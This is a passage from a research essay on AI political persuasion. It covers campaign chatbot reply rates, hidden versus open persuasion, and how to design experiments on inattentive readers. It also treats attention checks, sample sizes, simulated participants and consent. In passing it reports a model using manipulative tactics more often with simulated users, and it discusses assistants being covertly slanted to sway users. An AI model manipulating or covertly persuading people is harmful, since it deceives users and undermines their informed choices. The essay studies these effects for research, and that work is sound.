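The 1.7% reply rate comes from Tadepalli, who cites CBS News, and is a little higher than the other rates. He adds that only 10–20% of those who replied kept the conversation going for an hour or more. Out of 1,000 targeted voters, that is 17 who replied and two or three who continued for at least an hour.

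The other 983 may still have read the opening text. A Republican strategist told NPR that a human almost always writes and sends that text, and the AI takes over only when someone replies. The Wisconsin text asked whether voters had questions about Taylor's record "and why it matters". Someone who only glanced at it might have remembered her name, but reply figures don't measure that.

### How small a passive effect can be

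We can use the reply rate to work out how effective a passive message, one that people merely see, would need to be to match a chatbot. As an illustration, assume that everyone who replies moves 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale, about as far as people in paid studies, and that nobody else moves:

0.017 × 10 = 0.17 points on average

A passive message that reaches all the targeted voters would match the chatbot if it moved them 0.17 points on average. In the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 200-word message moved paid participants 6.1 points, so a similar message would need to keep only about 3% of that effect. If it kept 14%, the experts' median for YouTube adverts, its average effect on the targeted voters would be about five times the chatbot's. If it kept 1%, its average effect would be only about a third of the chatbot's.

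Both sides of this comparison could be wrong. If only the people who stayed for an hour moved 10 points, the chatbot's average effect would fall to between 0.02 and 0.03 points. Passive messages can also put people off. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that getting up to five political texts a day made her "super, super annoyed". If the opening text moved everyone who didn't reply about 0.17 points away from the candidate, it would cancel the gains from the conversations.

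The same method works for Kalla's experiment, which compared eight weeks of hidden arguments with a single open conversation. Suppose a persuader can either have everyone in a population use the hidden chatbot or invite them all to the open conversation. The two have the same average effect when the share who accept the invitation is:

0.034 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 9%

If fewer than 9% of people accept the open conversation, the hidden chatbot moves the population further. At an acceptance rate of 1.7%, the open conversation would move the population by 0.006 SD, compared with 0.034 SD for the hidden chatbot. The hidden chatbot could therefore have more total influence, even though Kalla found it much weaker per person.

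This assumes that people who accept an invitation would be persuaded as much as Kalla's participants, who had already joined a study, and that people who decline wouldn't be persuaded at all. It also assumes that both effects were measured equally soon and last equally long, although the effects of some hidden arguments had had weeks to fade. The threshold changes a lot under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Acceptance rate at which the two approaches match |
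|---|---|
| Measured effects of 0.034 and 0.36 SD | 9% |
| Effects on the yes-or-no policy item, 1 pp and 21 pp | 5% |
| The open effect fades to 0.14 SD while continued use keeps the hidden effect at 0.034 SD | 24% |
| The hidden effect is really 0.12 SD, near the top of its margin of error | 33% |
| The hidden effect is really zero | None, because the open conversation always does better |

The last possibility is the most serious problem, because Kalla's result is compatible with no hidden effect, and reaching more people doesn't increase total influence if none of them changes their mind. The two approaches are also available to different persuaders. A campaign can text a million voters, but it can't make them use a slanted assistant for eight weeks. The company that runs the assistant could slant it for all its users.

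### Why a real effect might not be visible

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in studies, we should already see its effects. Simon and Altay (2025) make a similar argument about the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluding that generative AI didn't have the outsized effects people had predicted and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

This is reasonable evidence against very large effects, but effects as small as those in the calculations would be almost impossible to detect. If the 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin became 10 percentage points more likely to vote for Taylor, she would gain about 1,000 votes. Taylor won easily, so a gain that small would not stand out in the result. Polls for the 2026 midterms missed by about four points in key races, so they could not detect an average shift of 0.17 points.

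A shift this small would also be hard to detect in an experiment. If answers on the 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation (SD) of 25, a shift of 0.17 points is 0.0068 SD. Researchers would need about 340,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or somewhat fewer if they adjusted for people's earlier answers.

An average effect can also hide a larger effect on the people who received the message. Economists sometimes calculate a persuasion rate, the share of people persuaded among those who received a message and wouldn't have acted anyway:

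persuasion rate = (yₜ − y_c) ÷ [r × (eₜ − e_c) × (1 − y₀)]

Here yₜ − y_c is the difference between the treated and untreated groups in the share who act, eₜ − e_c is the difference in the share who could have been exposed, *r* is the fraction of those people the message reached, and y₀ is the share who would have acted without it. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric that assigns blame, applies this formula to donations. The persuasion rate is 0.94% if the rhetoric reached everyone who could have been exposed, but 9.45% if it reached a tenth of them. The total number of donors it persuaded is the same in both cases.

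Tadepalli points to OpenAI's reports on covert influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. In the first report, published in 2024, none of the five operations scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI can report only on the operations it finds, which may be clumsier than the ones it misses, so the reports don't show that every operation fails.

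The failures are still informative about those operations. A persuasive post has no effect if nobody sees it, and although AI makes it easy to write more posts, it doesn't make anyone read them.

### Whether attention will become cheaper

Several commentators think getting people's attention is the main obstacle to AI persuasion. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit both harmful uses of AI and helpful ones, such as encouraging people to quit smoking.

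Ben Tappin, a lead author of the *Science* study, shares his co-authors' doubt that people will have such long conversations outside a survey. He wants policymakers and the public to be "clear-eyed" about the potential and limits of AI persuasion, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025).

Tadepalli concludes that AI's success at persuasion in studies doesn't carry over to the real world. He argues that people who volunteer for studies pay attention to the AI, probably hold their views less firmly, and treat the AI as a trusted source by default. Linch draws a stronger conclusion about the models themselves, rating their ability to persuade somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional. He gives more weight to his general impression of AI's limited impact in the world than to the experiments in which AI beat experts.

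However, limited impact is weak evidence of limited ability, because a chatbot that reaches 1% of voters will have little total influence no matter how persuasive it is. Linch defines persuasion broadly enough to include getting attention, so by his definition low reach is evidence of limited ability. But low reach is partly due to things unrelated to the model, such as people's dislike of campaign texts.

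These arguments are strongest for campaigns that have to interrupt people, and weaker for assistants, which people go to with questions. A company that wanted to influence an assistant's users wouldn't need to buy their attention. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of US adults used AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Roughly a quarter used them every day, and about four in ten used them to search for information.

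Some voters also ask assistants directly how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter in the Los Angeles mayoral primary who wanted to stop the Republican candidate, Spencer Pratt. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, gave her links to voter guides and advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of the council member Nithya Raman. A voter would be unlikely to give an unrequested text from a campaign as much attention.

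David Rand, who worked on both the election experiments and the *Science* study, told Futurism's *Based Voters* that AI companies could "meaningfully change people's minds" if they set up their models to favour one side. *Believe Me* similarly puts less weight on chatbots debating people than on whether the systems people use for information will be honest. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* considers a more extreme case, in which AI shapes almost everything people see and they can't avoid it. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out AI that controls what a platform recommends, so his evidence doesn't count against this kind of influence.

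More use of assistants doesn't necessarily mean more political influence. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still consume little political news even if AI use becomes widespread, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce. Someone who uses an assistant every day for recipes and emails may never give a hidden persuader like Kalla's a natural opportunity to discuss taxes. The paper also predicts that AI will have greater political effects where governments control its development and can build their preferred narratives into it.

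People whose attention is easy to get may also read closely. The voter in Los Angeles had thought about the race and wanted advice, so she probably read Claude's answer carefully. An evaluation with attentive participants may reasonably test influence on people like her, as long as it uses a chatbot they have chosen to consult. The man at the stove also went looking for an answer, but he read only a line or two of it. Usage figures count both of them the same way, so to estimate total influence, researchers would also need to know how many users read carefully and how many read only a line or two.

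## How to test persuasion on people who are barely paying attention

The man at the stove was busy with something else and could stop reading whenever he liked. Researchers can reproduce either condition in an experiment, but most methods reproduce only one.

### Keeping people busy or rushed

The simplest method is to give half the participants a second task, as Kruglanski and Thompson did when they had students remember a nine-digit number while reading. Because the task is assigned at random, a difference in persuasion between the two groups can be attributed to the task rather than to how interested or knowledgeable people are.

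Besides distracting people from the message, the task may tire or irritate them before they rate the policy, so the experiment needs a control group that does the task without seeing the message. Participants should report the number before they give their opinion. Otherwise the experiment will partly measure how people answer while distracted. The results may also not apply to people who find the subject boring, since a busy person may still care about it.

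Time limits work similarly. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) had people judge news headlines within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, then let them judge again without either constraint. On the second try, people believed false headlines less, but their belief in true ones hardly changed.

Limiting how long people have to answer mostly reduces how much they think, while limiting how long they have to read also reduces how much they take in. If a message persuades less under a reading limit, people may never have reached the argument. Researchers can separate the effect of thinking less from that of reading less by making the message short enough for everyone to finish and varying how long people have to consider it.

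### Letting people ignore the message

Both of these methods require people to look at the message, but a mock social media feed lets them scroll past it. Yourfeed, a tool that Epstein and Lin described in 2022, records how long each post stays on screen and which posts people like or share. Researchers could insert an AI-written post into half the participants' feeds and ask everyone's opinion later. Comparing the two groups would measure the post's effect across everyone who had it in their feed, including people who never stopped to read it.

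Time on screen is only a rough measure of attention. People also know the feed is part of a study, and it contains no posts from their friends, so they may read more evenly than they would at home.

A choice design goes further and estimates how a message would affect people who would normally avoid it. Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) randomly divide participants into three groups. One has to receive the message, another has to do something else, and the third can choose. If a share *a* of the third group chooses the message, then:

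effect on people who would choose it = (choice group − control group) ÷ a

effect on people who would avoid it = (message group − choice group) ÷ (1 − a)

Suppose 20% of people choose to talk with a campaign's chatbot. Average support for the campaign's policy is 50 in the control group, 58 in the group that has to talk with the chatbot and 52.4 in the group that can choose. The chatbot moves willing people by 2.4 ÷ 0.2 = 12 points and unwilling people by (8 − 2.4) ÷ 0.8 = 7 points. An ordinary evaluation would measure only the average shift of 8 points when everyone has to talk with it. If participation were voluntary, the average shift would be only 2.4 points, because the unwilling 80% would never start a conversation.

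The calculation assumes that people respond to a message in the same way whether they chose it or researchers assigned it. It is also imprecise when few people choose the message. If only 20% do, dividing by 0.2 makes any error five times as large. De Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues (2019) studied partisan news using a related design that also asks people what they would prefer to watch. They found that partisan news could polarise people who would normally have avoided it as well as its regular audience.

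### Putting the message inside another activity

The bookshop in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* is a good example of how to deliver a message during a real task. Participants' choice of book was both the task and the measured outcome, so nobody had to ask them whether the AI had persuaded them.

Researchers could measure the effect of attention in a task like this by telling a randomly chosen half of the shoppers that they will have to explain their choice afterwards, which should make them read more carefully. If the AI had less influence on that group, careful reading probably protects people. Researchers could also make the choice matter more, because people may follow advice about a cheap novel that they would question if they were buying a laptop.

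AI may sometimes influence people in everyday use without being instructed to persuade them. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) studied spoken conversations with GPT-4o. To make the conversations resemble ordinary use, the researchers left persuasive instructions out of the prompt, so the model only had to maintain an opinion. This makes the test more realistic but gives researchers less control over what each person hears.

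The most realistic option is to have consenting participants use a modified assistant in their daily lives, as Kalla did for eight weeks. Such a study captures how often people raise a topic and how soon they stop reading. A small effect can be hard to explain, so researchers should record how many relevant answers each person received and how long each answer stayed on screen.

Researchers need to choose topics that come up often. If only one user in ten asks about a policy, detecting the average effect across all users takes 100 times as many participants as it would if everyone asked.

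### Measuring attention before the message

All these experiments may still include people who don't read anything carefully. Researchers can identify them with a mock vignette, a short neutral passage followed by factual questions about it. The passage might describe a town's new rules on removing hazardous plants. Everyone reads it and answers the questions just before software assigns them to a group, and their answers show roughly how carefully they are reading at that point.

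Experiments with mock vignettes have already produced evidence on how inattentive readers respond to ordinary text. In one American experiment, a passage criticising student loan forgiveness reduced support for it by nearly 20 percentage points among people who answered all three vignette questions correctly, but by only about 4 points among those who answered none correctly. This counts against the idea that inattentive people are generally easier to persuade. However, some of those who got every question wrong may also have answered the opinion questions carelessly, which would make them look harder to persuade than they were.

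Attentive and inattentive readers also differ in other ways. Younger people tend to do worse on mock vignettes, for example, so a comparison of the two groups could partly reflect age. Combining the vignette questions with a randomly assigned second task would show both how naturally inattentive people respond and how distraction affects everyone.

A test before the message might make people read more carefully. Researchers can check this by skipping the test for some participants. In experiments where they did this, the messages had about the same effect with or without the test.

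### Why excluding people afterwards biases the result

Measuring attention after the message instead, and excluding anyone who missed the point, can bias the result because the message may have affected who passes the attention check. Suppose an AI's argument changes nobody's opinion of a tax policy. Half the participants are interested in politics and rate the policy 60 on average, while the other half are uninterested and rate it 40. The average is therefore 50 with or without the argument.

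Afterwards, everyone answers a question about what they read. The argument bores uninterested people, so only 40% of them pass, compared with 80% of interested people. In the control group, which reads about something else, 60% of both interested and uninterested people pass.

| | Interested people who pass | Uninterested people who pass | Average rating among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the argument | 80% | 40% | 53.3 |
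| Control group | 60% | 60% | 50.0 |

After excluding everyone who failed, the researchers would conclude that the argument had moved people by 3.3 points, when it had only changed who remained in the data. Comparing overall pass rates wouldn't reveal the problem, because the rate is 60% in both groups. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) prove in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* that equal failure rates don't make such exclusions safe.

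They also repeated an experiment on support for a nuclear strike with 2,733 people and kept those who failed the check. Many of the people the original method would have excluded had read that nuclear weapons were moderately more effective than conventional ones, but answered that they were much more effective. Excluding these people hid that a moderate advantage raised support for a strike about as much as a large one. A wrong answer can reflect how someone interpreted a message as well as how closely they read it.

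The mistake is common. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, reviewed 75 articles with experiments in three leading political science journals and found that 46.7% excluded people or adjusted their results using something the treatment could have affected. The resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction.

The remedy is to keep everyone in the sample and compare the groups as originally assigned. Researchers can then report separate results for people who did well or badly on the mock vignette, because the message came later and couldn't have changed those scores. In a social media feed, they can likewise measure attention by how long people looked at neutral posts shown before the persuasive one. Time spent on the persuasive post isn't a safe measure, because the post itself can affect it.

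### When and where to ask for opinions

Asking people about a policy right after a message reveals what the study is about and makes them think about a subject they may have ignored until then. *The AI's Poker Face* partly deals with this by also asking about social media and climate change alongside the belief it studied.

A more thorough solution is to collect opinions in a survey that seems unrelated to the experiment. Broockman and Kalla (2016) did this when they studied canvassers who talked to Florida voters about prejudice against transgender people. The voters answered online surveys that appeared unrelated to the visit, and the reduction in prejudice was still present three months later. An AI study could similarly use a general opinion survey that asks about ten policies, only one of which the assistant had discussed.

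The first survey should also come well before the experiment. Measuring opinions beforehand makes the results more precise, but asking just before the message gets people thinking about the topic. If researchers ask two weeks earlier, among many other questions, most people will probably have stopped thinking about it.

Follow-up surveys are especially important here because the ELM predicts that attitudes formed with little thought fade sooner. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the shift in the election study by Lin and colleagues remained weeks later.

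Inattentive people may be less likely to answer a second survey. If most of them drop out, the results will again describe mainly attentive people. Paying more for the second survey than for the first would help, and researchers should report how many people with low vignette scores came back.

### How many people a test needs

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means that if the effect is real, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting it. They also usually accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. With two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

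n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations (SD), and *r* is the correlation between people's opinions before and after the experiment. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from 80% power. If researchers have no earlier measure of opinion, *r* is zero.

| Effect to detect | Earlier measure of opinion | People per group |
|---|---|---|
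| 0.36 SD, as in Kalla's open conversation | None | About 121 |
| 0.034 SD, as in Kalla's hidden persuasion | None | About 13,600 |
| 0.034 SD | Correlates 0.8 with the later one | About 4,900 |

The hidden effect is about a tenth as large as the open one, so detecting it takes more than 100 times as many people. Measuring people's opinions beforehand helps because much of the variation in their later answers comes from opinions they already had. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones removes 64% of the variation in the later ones and reduces the required sample by 64%.

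Kalla's groups had about 1,050 people each, if they were equal in size. Even with such an earlier measure, an experiment that large would have 80% power only for effects of at least 0.07 SD, twice the effect he found. Salvi and colleagues aimed for 400 people per group to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points in book choices, but that would be far too few to detect a one-point change in support for a policy.

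Comparing attentive and inattentive people takes a larger sample than finding an effect in either group. Suppose a message moves undistracted people by 0.36 SD and distracted people by 0.18 SD. Measuring the gap takes four groups, because distracted and undistracted readers each need their own control group. The gap is half the size of the larger effect, and its estimate includes sampling error from four averages instead of two. Without an earlier measure of opinion, researchers would need about 970 people per group to detect the gap, compared with 121 per group to detect the larger effect.

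### An experiment on attention, arguments and source

One experiment could test the main predictions about distraction. Participants would read an AI-written answer about a sweetener that few people have heard of. The answer would contain either strong or weak arguments, which other people had already rated after reading them carefully. It would cite either a well-known medical organisation or an unknown website as a peripheral cue. Half the participants would keep an eight-digit number in mind while reading.

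These three differences produce eight versions. Two control groups would read about something unrelated, one of them while remembering a number. Everyone would complete a mock vignette first. They would answer the opinion questions the next day and again a month later, in a general survey about food.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Distracted people move further than undistracted people, even when the arguments are strong | Ordinary evaluations understate how far AI moves distracted people |
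| Distracted people move less, whatever the arguments and source | Ordinary evaluations overstate how far AI moves distracted people |
| Distracted people move less when the arguments are strong, but further when the arguments are weak and the source is trusted | Evaluations overstate the effect of good arguments and miss the effect of poor ones with a trusted name attached |
| Both groups move by nearly the same amount | Results from attentive people apply to distracted people too |

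The sample must be large enough to distinguish the last result from a failure to detect a difference. If each control group is four times the size of each message group, about 4,500 people in total would give 80% power to detect an average difference of 0.1 SD between distracted and undistracted people. For any single version of the message, the experiment could detect a difference of about 0.16 SD.

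This assumes that opinions two weeks earlier correlate 0.8 with opinions afterwards, which is optimistic for a sweetener people have never thought about. With a correlation of 0.5, the experiment would need about 9,400 people.

Everyone in this experiment would still have to look at the answer. Another group could try to find a recipe on a mock search page that shows the answer at the top and that they are free to leave. If distracted readers were easy to persuade but people on the search page hardly changed their minds, the obstacle would probably be getting them to read the answer at all.

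### Simulated participants

Language models can also simulate participants, which would make large samples cheap. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025), 1,129 Americans either read a text about climate change and plastic or talked to a chatbot about them. The researchers repeated the experiment with simulated participants, based on the real participants' characteristics, and synthetic ones, based on invented profiles.

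Real people's support for climate policies rose by about 1.4 points out of 100 after a conversation with a chatbot that didn't adapt to the individual. Simulated participants moved by about 5 points and synthetic ones by about 10. The models therefore exaggerated the change by three to seven times, even though the people in the study were supposed to be reading.

The study gives little reason to expect the models to rank persuasion strategies correctly. A correct ranking would make it matter less if they overstated every effect by the same factor. The strategies that left synthetic participants with the highest support tended to leave real people with the lowest (a correlation of −0.91), but with only four strategies, this could easily be due to chance.

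Simulations are probably even less suitable for studying low attention. A language model processes the whole message, whereas a bored person may stop after the first line. Researchers can tell the model to act distracted, but its answers will reflect what it has learned about how distracted people are supposed to behave. Simulated users can also change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often in computer-generated conversations than with real people. Simulations are still useful for finding faults in an experiment before anyone takes part.

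### Consent when people must not notice

Participants normally learn what a study involves before they agree to it, but telling them that an AI will try to persuade them changes the result. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, showing people the chatbot's aim and instructions halved its persuasive effect. The researchers had chosen issues on which AI had been persuasive before. Even the general warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reduced persuasion by about half, so a vaguer consent form might not solve the problem.

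One compromise is to ask people in advance whether they are willing to join studies that involve deception, as Salvi and colleagues did through Prolific. In a longer study, researchers could tell people that their assistant may sometimes give one-sided answers over the next two months, without saying when or about what. They could also randomly vary how specific this notice is and measure how much that changes the persuasive effect. In the secret Reddit experiment, researchers did not ask the people they tried to persuade for consent.

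Cover stories can hide the purpose of a study from people who have agreed to take part. Akbulut and colleagues told participants in their finance and health experiments that they were trying out a new AI platform. They also made up the investments and supplements, arguing that causing real harm in an experiment is indefensible. Using made-up products makes their study safer, but it can't show how an AI would influence someone choosing a medicine they will actually take. Researchers can reduce the risk of testing real products by using only true claims and randomly assigning people to hear arguments for or against the product.

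Someone who skimmed the message may also skim the debriefing, in which researchers explain the deception. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz, which makes it harder for participants to leave without understanding what happened. In *The AI's Poker Face*, the researchers told participants what instructions the AI had received and gave them further reading.

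In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, correcting what the AI had said reversed the increase in belief in conspiracy theories. But people don't always give up an impression when they learn that it had no basis. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave people invented scores on a task and then told them the scores were invented, yet the scores still affected how well people thought they had done. A fuller explanation that described how such impressions can persist worked better.

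It also helps to let people undo what they did under the AI's influence. Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and then let participants choose again between their book and the money. The researchers later couldn't supply the books, so they paid participants the retail price instead.

A follow-up survey makes it harder to decide when to explain the study to participants. If researchers do it immediately, they can't measure how long the influence would have lasted. If they wait a month, people may act on what the AI told them before they learn what the study was. Waiting is easier to justify when the claims are true and the subject is a minor policy or a novel than when someone might change their medication or their vote.
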